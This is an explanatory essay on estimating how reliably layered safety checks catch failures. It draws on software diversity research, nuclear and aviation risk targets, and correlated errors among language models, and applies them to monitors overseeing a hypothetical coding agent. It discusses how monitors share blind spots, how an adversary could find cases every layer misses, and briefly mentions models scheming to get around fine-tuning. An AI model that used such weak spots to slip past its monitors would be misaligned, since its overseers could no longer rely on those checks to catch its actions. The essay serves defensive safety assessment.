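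In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared their results with those of a 28th, thoroughly tested program.

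Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs shared far more failures than the average suggests. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. Version 8, also from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20 failed on every one of those tests. This is the worst case described above, since a system that needs only one of these two programs to be right would fail exactly as often as version 8 alone.

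The programmers had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these faults, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

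The programs were short, most of the students had less than a year of work experience, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that redundancy still helped, because systems that took a majority vote among three of the programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these systems were considerably worse than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system.

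### Why working separately is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. They imagine the whole population of programs that people might write for a specification. For each input, θ is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Two programs drawn independently from this population have the same θ, so the covariance becomes a variance:

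P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic problem, some inputs are harder than others, so two separately written programs will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

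Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up problem that has five possible inputs and four possible programs. One input arrives 99% of the time, and all four programs handle it correctly. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two randomly chosen programs both fail on 0.37%. If the programs failed independently, both would fail on only 0.0034%, which is 110 times too low. Monitors built by two teams from similar language models and training data could also fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never meet.

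Developers can try to avoid this by making the teams work differently, for example with different programming languages and test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own θ, so the general formula, with its covariance term, applies again. If what is hard for one method is easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

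The possible gain over independence is small, however. Suppose each of the coding agent's two monitors still misses half of 40 hard actions, but each has a different 40, which are easy for the other. About 0.21% of dangerous actions then get past both monitors, compared with 0.25% under independence and 1.1% if the same actions are hard for both. Most of the benefit of diversity comes from removing the positive covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but its errors had been planted, and Littlewood and colleagues call the case contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

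Using different detection methods also helps less reliably when a system follows a majority vote. If a system has two monitors and either can raise the alarm, two different methods work better on average than two copies of the same method, provided the methods are equally good. Mixing methods can make the system worse when it has three monitors and raises an alarm only if at least two agree.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

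Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the study controlled for company and model type. A more accurate monitor may therefore miss fewer cases than the one it replaces, but the other monitors may also miss a larger share of those cases.

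These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. For monitors that either flag or pass an action, the percentage would always be 100%, because two monitors that miss the same dangerous action have given the same wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to what a safety argument needs. The best of the 15 models tested answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. Fifteen models with independent errors would all be wrong on only 0.003% of the questions, even if each model got half of them wrong.

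It helps little that one of the 15 models is nearly always right, because someone who needs an answer can't tell which one to trust. Detectors have an advantage here, because a developer can treat an alarm from any of them as an alarm from the system, but the developer then also gets the false alarms from all 15.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. If the errors are of similar size, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the error variance by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. The paper reports typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because the human figures come from an earlier study and because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

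A monitor can also share blind spots with the model it checks. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges by treating their answers as correct. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

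None of these experiments measured how often a monitor misses dangerous actions by a similar agent, but the earlier example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the coding agent avoids every dangerous action it recognises, and overlooks the same kinds of danger as the monitor. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions it could take, it takes the 50 it fails to recognise, of which 20 are hard and 30 are easy. The monitor misses half of the hard ones and 3% of the easy ones, about 11 in all. Its miss rate on this agent is therefore 22%, although tests on all 1,000 actions would give 5%.

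An adversary who can search for cases that every layer misses can push the joint miss rate higher still.

### Measuring the layers together

The most direct remedy is to run all the detectors on the same dangerous cases and count the cases they all miss. If two monitors are tested on 1,000 staged actions and both miss the same 11, the 95% upper bound on their joint miss rate is 1.8%. This doesn't require assuming that the detectors miss cases independently, and the developer needs only one set of cases. The cases still have to resemble those in deployment, particularly in the share that are hard to detect.

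The method becomes impractical when the detectors are very good. If each misses one case in 1,000, independence predicts that both miss one in a million, and confirming that would take about three million dangerous cases. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. The assumption would also save the most testing at that level of reliability.

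Testers can learn more by recording each detector's misses as well as the joint ones. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives an example with two separate subsystems, called channels, either of which can shut down a plant. It assumes that the channels' failure rates are known to be 0.001 and 0.0005, and that before testing, every joint failure rate up to 0.0005 is equally likely.

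| Record over 10,000 demands | Median estimate of the joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| No tests yet | 0.00025 |
| 10 failures of one channel and 5 of the other, none shared | 0.00005 |
| 10 failures of one channel and 5 of the other, with 5 shared | 0.00044 |
| No failures of either channel | 0.00042 |

In the last row, a perfect record surprisingly makes the estimate worse than it was before testing. With these failure rates, we would expect about 15 failures between the two channels. A record with no failures is more likely if the channels tend to fail on the same demands, because fewer demands then cause any failure. Separate failures are more reassuring because they show one channel working where the other failed. Someone who recorded only that the whole system never failed would estimate 0.00007 in both cases.

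### Detectors that use different signals

Developers can also choose detectors that are less likely to miss the same actions. One monitor might read the coding agent's written reasoning, while a separate check compares the files before and after each task. The second detector's value depends on its miss rate on the actions that the first has missed, which was 22% in the example with hard and easy actions. A file check that misses 15% of dangerous actions, independently of the first monitor, would also miss 15% of the actions the first monitor misses. The joint miss rate would be 0.75% instead of 1.1%, even though the file check alone misses three times as many dangerous actions as the detector it replaces.

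Detectors that use different signals can still miss the same cases. Littlewood and colleagues note that different sensors make shared hardware failures less likely, but the people who design the processing may still find the same situations difficult. They therefore want evidence for any claim that two such systems seldom fail together. A probe that reads a model's internal activations and a monitor that reads its text could miss the same cases if their developers trained both on the same labelled examples.

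Separate detectors may also depend on the same component to act on their alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Anthropic's bioweapon filters had a similar weakness, since a single setting controlled both blocking and logging.

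### A channel that may be perfect

The A340 incident comes from *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012). Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which it is legitimate to multiply two small numbers. The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor's two shutdown systems. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so they call it "possibly perfect".

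If channel A has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of *p*ₐ, and channel B has a probability *q* of being imperfect, then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*ₐ × *q*

Suppose the coding agent's monitor misses 5% of attempts to delete the company's main database, and a simple gate refuses any deletion that a person has not approved. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the gate has a flaw. If the gate has no flaw, it stops every unapproved deletion. If it has one, Littlewood and Rushby's method assumes the worst case, in which the gate fails every time the monitor does. An unapproved deletion can therefore get through only if the monitor misses it and the gate has a flaw, and the probability of both is at most 5% × 1%, or 0.05%.

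Multiplying the rates would be wrong if the gate were replaced by a second monitor with a 1% miss rate, even though the product would be the same. An attempt that the first monitor misses is probably a hard one, so the second monitor is more likely to miss it too. Multiplying works for the gate because a hard attempt doesn't make a flaw in the gate any more likely. However, the resulting 0.05% is an average over a 99% chance that no unapproved deletion will ever get through and a 1% chance that up to 5% of attempts will.

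An assessor's beliefs about the two channels can still be linked. If the monitor keeps failing because the developer has misunderstood what counts as a deletion, the gate may have the same flaw. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability *C* that a common cause makes both channels fail, so the bound becomes roughly *C* + *p*ₐ × *q*. They consider 0.00001 a cautious value for *C* in a well-designed safety system. With 0.001 for *p*ₐ and 0.01 for *q*, the total is 0.00002, and improving the channels can't bring it below the 0.00001 that comes from *C*.

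They also describe a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that assumes nothing about how the beliefs are linked. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*ₐ is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that *q* is below 0.0001, can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below one in 100 million.

The probability of imperfection needs its own evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suggest proofs and other strict checks, or a record of fault-free products from the same development process. They think having no faults is a realistic goal for inherently simple products. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, treat the probability as the share of a development process's products that are imperfect. An assessor can learn about this share from earlier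 products, although a clean record can't prove that any of them was perfect.

A learned detector can hardly meet these conditions. Nobody has defined "dangerous action" precisely enough to prove such a detector correct, and it is far too complex for people to check by inspection. Littlewood and Rushby also say that a developer must replace the whole channel after a single failure in testing, so retraining a monitor on the cases it missed would not restore the claim.

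Even for a simple channel, the formula can mislead an assessor who updates it carelessly. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, shows that failures of channel A can lead to the prediction that the system is certainly perfect, because the method assumes that an imperfect channel B fails whenever A does. If the monitor misses one deletion and the gate blocks it, that assumption implies that the gate is perfect. The assumption was meant to be pessimistic, but here it gives a far too optimistic result, because a gate with a rare flaw would probably have blocked the deletion too.

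The simple gate also covers only the danger it was built for. It stops the agent from deleting the main database, but not from weakening a security check in the code. For dangers that no simple rule can define, the developer still has to measure how often the learned detectors miss the same cases.

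## How doubt about the argument itself limits the claim

A developer can measure every detector correctly, alone and together, and still reach a wrong figure, because the argument that combines the measurements may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The reader needs the probability whether it is sound or not:

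total risk = P(sound) × calculated risk + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Possible flaws then add one in a million to the total chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure. Even if that figure were zero, the total would be one in a million.

The same doubts would hardly affect a large calculated risk, changing 10% to 9.99%. Because the total falls in this case, one could object that unknown mistakes might make a system safer than calculated as well as more dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but a risk calculated at one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by much more.

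Safety engineers use the same formula. Bloomfield and Rushby call it "chain of confidence" reasoning and credit it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018). *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies it to new aircraft. If a regulator is 99% confident that the chance of catastrophic failure per flight is at most one in a billion, and sure that it is at most one in 1,000, the regulator can claim only about one in 100,000 for the next flight. An assessor who can't rule out that the system always fails must set the risk if flawed to 1, which gives the bound *x* + *y* − *xy* from conservative Bayesian inference.

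### A flaw in a collider's safety report

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists reasoned from natural collisions between cosmic rays that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. Possible mistakes would then add more to the total risk than the physicists' two in a billion, unless the chance of disaster after a mistake was below one in 1.5 million.

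Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues rightly cite the case as proof that experts overlook flaws. But the corrected estimate was lower than the original one, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the risk was underestimated.

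Arguments can fail in their theory, their model or their calculations. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues therefore split the first factor in their formula:

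P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

For the coding agent, the theory might be an account of how AI systems come to misbehave, and the model might be a list of ways the agent could cause harm. Rechecking the arithmetic reduces doubt about the calculation, but not about the theory or the model.

### The risk if the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues think the hardest input to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist who analysed this danger spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure that an analysis is free of even simple mistakes, such as a miscopied number.

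Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. A physicist might reply that most conceivable flaws in the report have nothing to do with whether such black holes exist, so the chance is lower than 0.15%. The formula can't resolve this disagreement because it takes the chance of disaster given a flaw as an input.

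The answer also depends on what counts as a flaw. One critic of the RHIC analysis found that different versions misstated the risk figures, perhaps through typing errors. Counting typing errors makes flaws common but rarely dangerous, while counting only mistakes that hide a real hazard makes flaws rarer and much worse. An assessor can use either definition, but must use the same one for both inputs.

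Bloomfield and Rushby describe this input slightly differently, as the risk "absent this argument", which is easier to estimate. For the coding agent, it is the risk the developer would have assumed if nobody had written the safety argument. That estimate may still be too low, because a serious flaw in the argument could be a sign that the developer was careless elsewhere too.

### How often arguments fail

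As further evidence of how often people make mistakes, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flaws is presumably higher.

Simple slips are more common. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. One study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues suggest that careful risk analysts might get one in 1,000 simple calculations wrong.

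None of these figures comes from safety arguments. A better guide would be how often approved systems turn out to be less safe than claimed, and by how much. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study this. Aviation has suitable records, because regulators issue airworthiness directives when they find dangerous flaws in aircraft they have already approved. AI has no such records yet. External reviewers found serious gaps in DeepMind's scheming argument, but one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and an argument with gaps can still have a true conclusion.

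### Fifty copies of one language model

Without a record of failures, assessors have to ask for judgements. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They set the model's randomness high to encourage varied answers. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that favoured copies whose answers had varied least between rounds, whether or not those answers were well informed.

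Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They measured calibration, which is good when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use later news.

This is encouraging, but good calibration doesn't require much insight. If 40 of the 100 answers were "yes", a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated. The panel's estimates were less extreme than the human ones, which can improve calibration without making the panel better at predicting which events will happen.

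A hundred questions are also too few to test the small probabilities that matter here. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 safety arguments a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the true chance were five times higher, there would still be a 61% chance that none was flawed, in which case the expert would look right.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters in a safety argument about cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for developers having an incentive not to shut a system down, and gave only 19% to the eighth, models scheming to get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, each estimate had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points, so the method is fairly repeatable. But 50 copies of a model share its blind spots, and nobody knows the right answers to these questions. Several of the panel's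 largest disagreements with Metaculus were about political or organisational decisions, and whether to shut down a profitable system is also a decision of this kind.

A newer model may well forecast better, and Barrett and colleagues also suggest mixed panels of people and models. But no one could check how well calibrated either is on safety questions without a set of such questions with known outcomes.

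### Calculated and observed nuclear accidents

The nuclear industry can compare its calculated risks with a long historical record. Its analysts use lists of accident scenarios and data on component failures to calculate how often a reactor core should be damaged. *Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis, 2014) contrasts this method with estimating the frequency from accidents that have happened at whole plants.

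*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the calculated rate of core damage with the operating record. At a cautious calculated rate of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, the world's reactors should have had about one such event in their 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation. They had three, or five if you count the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately.

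This gap is weaker evidence of error than it appears. If 1.5 events were expected, three or more would occur by chance 19% of the time. The Fukushima reactors also shared a cause, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. But many calculated rates are lower, and at one event per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 2,000.

*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) concludes that the accident record rules out the industry's risk calculations with very high confidence, even after allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that statistical studies have "almost universally" found that the calculations greatly understate the risk.

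One difficulty is deciding what counts as an accident. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reports that there is no authoritative public record of nuclear accidents. Using a reconstructed record, it estimates a 14% chance of an accident at the top level of the international severity scale somewhere in the world within five years, but a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above.

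A more serious objection is that the historical average mixes old reactors with improved ones. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, used near misses, which are more common than accidents. It found major improvements since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and a recent rate of core damage close to the calculated values, mainly for Western second-generation reactors. Spencer Wheatley and Didier Sornette worked on both this study and the critical 2015 one, so the dispute isn't simply between the industry and its opponents. The near-miss study uses parts of the industry's own method, so it is only a partly independent check.

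The operating record can't test the boldest claims. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites the manufacturer Areva's estimate of one core-damage incident per 1.6 million years for each reactor of a new design. Data from older reactors can't test this estimate because their design is different, and the new reactors would have to run for far longer than anyone can wait.

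For the cautious figure of one in 10,000, the observed rate was about two to five times the calculated rate. AI developers have no comparable operating record, and they won't build one up for a system that changes every few months.

### When a better detector stops helping

Critics can object that this reasoning makes every strong claim impossible, since nobody can rule out an unknown mistake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry, called Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block any activity by imagining a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. No known mechanism links dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out. That reply doesn't help the developer of a coding agent, because there are obvious ways an agent with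 access to company servers might do harm.

Doubt about one argument needn't be doubt about the conclusion. The main LHC safety analysis gave three arguments that the collider was safe. First, physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate. Second, if they didn't, cosmic rays would also make them naturally, and the collider's could be dangerous while the natural ones were harmless only if black holes lost their electric charge quickly, which also seems unlikely. Third, if both those arguments fail, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real, though multiplying their chances of failure would be too optimistic because they share some physics.

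Engineers can do something similar with a backup claim, a weaker claim that should hold even if the main one is wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the rest have a one in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight. Without the one in 100 limit, the passenger could claim only that the risk is at most about one in ten. Backup claims help most before the system has a long accident-free record.

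A developer can also use the formula to decide where to focus effort. Suppose the coding agent's safety argument puts the risk of serious harm at one in a million tasks. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the agent would cause serious harm in one task in 1,000.

| Improvement | Total risk per million tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| Detectors miss a tenth as many dangerous actions | 50 |
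| Chance of a flaw falls from 5% to 2.5% | 26 |
| A backup limits the risk if flawed to one in 10,000 | 6 |

A tenfold improvement in the detectors barely changes the total. The developer would do far better to have outsiders check the argument or let the agent work only on copies of files that staff can restore.

The second row rests on the assumption that better detectors would not help if the argument were flawed. This is true if the flaw lets actions bypass every detector, for example through unmonitored traffic. But if the developer has overlooked a type of dangerous action, a better monitor might still catch some of those actions, which would also reduce the risk if the argument is flawed. Before making an improvement, the developer should therefore ask whether it would still work if the argument were wrong.

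The 5% and the one in 1,000 are guesses, but the developer can check how much the conclusion depends on them. With a 5% chance of a flaw, improving the detectors tenfold would reduce risk more than halving that chance would only if the risk under a flawed argument were below about one in 28,000 tasks.

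## Whether numeric risk targets improve decisions

To decide whether to release the coding agent, its developer needs a risk target to compare with the calculated risk of 6 or 51 serious harms per million tasks. The developer's limit of one in a million tasks is so far only a round number. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical targets for decades and have published the reasoning behind them.

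### Where the targets came from

Britain's nuclear risk limits grew out of the public planning inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after an inquiry into a station at Hinkley Point. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk, which means being willing to live with it for some benefit while someone keeps trying to reduce it, from accepting a risk, which means being content to leave it as it is.

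HSE chose its limits largely by looking at risks that people already ran.

| Yearly risk of death | What HSE used it for | Comparison or origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face | About the highest risk in ordinary industries, though fishermen and divers face more |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
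| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear stations | A proposal from the Hinkley Point inquiry |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | A broadly acceptable risk | Electrocution at home |

Even when a risk is under the limit, British law requires operators to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it further unless the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. In most jobs this duty matters more than the limit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the average worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident as less than 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the most HSE would tolerate.

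Aviation's target of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to Concorde, according to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, but checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical. They therefore assumed that an airliner has at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure, and gave each an equal share:

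10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target applies to each kind of failure separately. Murray and colleagues convert it to one catastrophe every 114,155 aircraft-years of continuous flight. If an airliner had 100 kinds of failure, each exactly at the limit, there would be a catastrophe about every 1,142 aircraft-years.

The FAA also doesn't rely on the numeric target alone. Designers must not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Meeting the target isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

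### What a target is good for

A published number gives people something definite to dispute. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a stricter limit for the public than HSE had proposed, and HSE adopted his 1 in 100,000 as its benchmark for new stations. Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to make that a standard because the average depends on who is counted, such as whether temporary staff are included. They would probably not have reached that detail if they had been arguing only about whether a plant was "safe enough".

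Numbers also let people compare risks and find out which forecasts were wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage from cyberattacks is very hard to disprove. If a risk model instead predicts ten times the damage and the yearly figures barely change, its developers know they need to correct it.

A numeric target can also give engineers a point at which to stop, which a general instruction to reduce risk does not. HSE considered it unreasonable to spend money on further improvements once the yearly risk was below one in a million, as long as existing precautions stayed in place.

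Targets can also settle practical details, such as how often to check for a hidden fault. In one FAA example, such a fault develops at a rate of 4 per million hours and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that an aircraft has it can reach 4 in 1,000. A catastrophe also requires a second, unlikely failure, and the combined probability is only one in a billion for a flight of two and a half hours. The design is still unacceptable because the FAA separately limits the probability of the hidden fault to 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would meet that limit.

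AI developers could similarly limit how long a monitor may go unchecked. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months on its contractors' traffic, a hidden fault of this kind. A harm rate averaged over all traffic could have looked satisfactory throughout, but a limit on the time between checks would have required someone to inspect the filters.

### Sizewell B

The best-documented case of evidence that was hard to reconcile with a numeric target is the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, which Bishop and colleagues describe. The software in the reactor's main protection system had to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no higher than 0.0001. HSE thought this was about the lowest pfd anyone could justify for software.

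The nuclear industry's experts examined the suppliers' development process, the software's test results, and a static analysis of the finished program. They could not agree that this evidence supported the figure of 0.0001 with enough confidence.

Assessors then went back to the safety case for the whole plant. Sizewell B also had a simpler, hardware-based protection system, and the reactor needed only one of the two to work. They found that the plant would still meet its requirements if the software had a pfd of 0.001, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the hardware. The regulators accepted the software at the new figure based on qualitative evidence, such as the quality of the production process and extensive static analysis. After the reactor was licensed, engineers ran the software through many tests representative of real operation, and the results supported 0.001 with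 high confidence.

Relaxing the requirement can be defended because the original 0.0001 was only one part's share of a target for the plant. If the two systems fail independently, making one requirement ten times weaker and the other ten times stricter does not change the probability that both fail. The order of events is harder to defend, because the regulators relaxed the figure after the evidence had fallen short, and the tests that vindicated them came after the licence.

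Nobody stated how confident the assessors were in 0.001, how confident the regulator had to be to approve it, or how far confidence in 0.0001 had fallen short. These omissions matter because the plant's safety case needed a pfd for its calculations. Under the worst-case rule from conservative Bayesian inference, 99% confidence in 0.001 supports a pfd of only 0.011, while 99.99% confidence supports 0.0011. The right input could therefore have varied tenfold depending on the assessors' confidence.

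After the licensing, a study group set up by the government's nuclear safety advisers recommended that regulators define how much confidence an "adequate" safety case needs. During its discussions, someone proposed a companion to ALARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP). A developer would keep collecting evidence until removing more doubt cost more than it was worth. For the coding agent, going from 95% to 99% confidence in the one-in-a-million claim would take about 4.6 million harmless tasks instead of 3 million, and the developer would have to justify stopping at either point. But ALARP works alongside an upper limit on risk, and ACARP would similarly need a minimum level of confidence, because otherwise a developer short of money could call 60% reasonable.

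Regulators had not adopted ACARP by 2011, when Bishop and colleagues published their account. The nuclear Safety Assessment Principles of 2006 did require "confidence-building", in which a team independent of the suppliers checks the finished software and independent assessors review the test programme. These activities are sensible, but the principles include no way to measure how much confidence they produce.

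### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that some targets are too strict for anyone to show that software meets them, and Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Bishop and colleagues mention railway signalling systems with a requirement of one in a trillion. Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rule of thumb that assessors who know nothing about a system except that it has run for a certain time without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of lasting as long again.

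Engineers check designs against aviation's target by combining the known failure rates of parts, in designs where several parts must fail together to cause an accident, rather than by flying whole aircraft for that long. The FAA intends the numbers only for hazards that can be controlled statistically. This method works well for pumps and valves, but not for software faults or a monitor's blind spots, because no catalogue lists their failure rates.

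HSE's approach transfers better to AI. HSE did not accept claims that software had a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000, and it required modern plants to have a simpler hardwired backup. The software target was then modest enough to test, as the engineers at Sizewell B eventually did.

### Numbers worked backwards from the target

Analysts who know the target know what result their estimates must produce. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, later wrote in a memoir about reading NASA's failure probabilities for the parts of an engine. He concluded that someone had chosen them to add up to 1 in 100,000.

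Concorde's regulators also worked backwards from a total risk target, which they divided among 100 kinds of failure. But they were setting requirements that the manufacturers then had to meet with evidence, whereas NASA used its figures in place of evidence.

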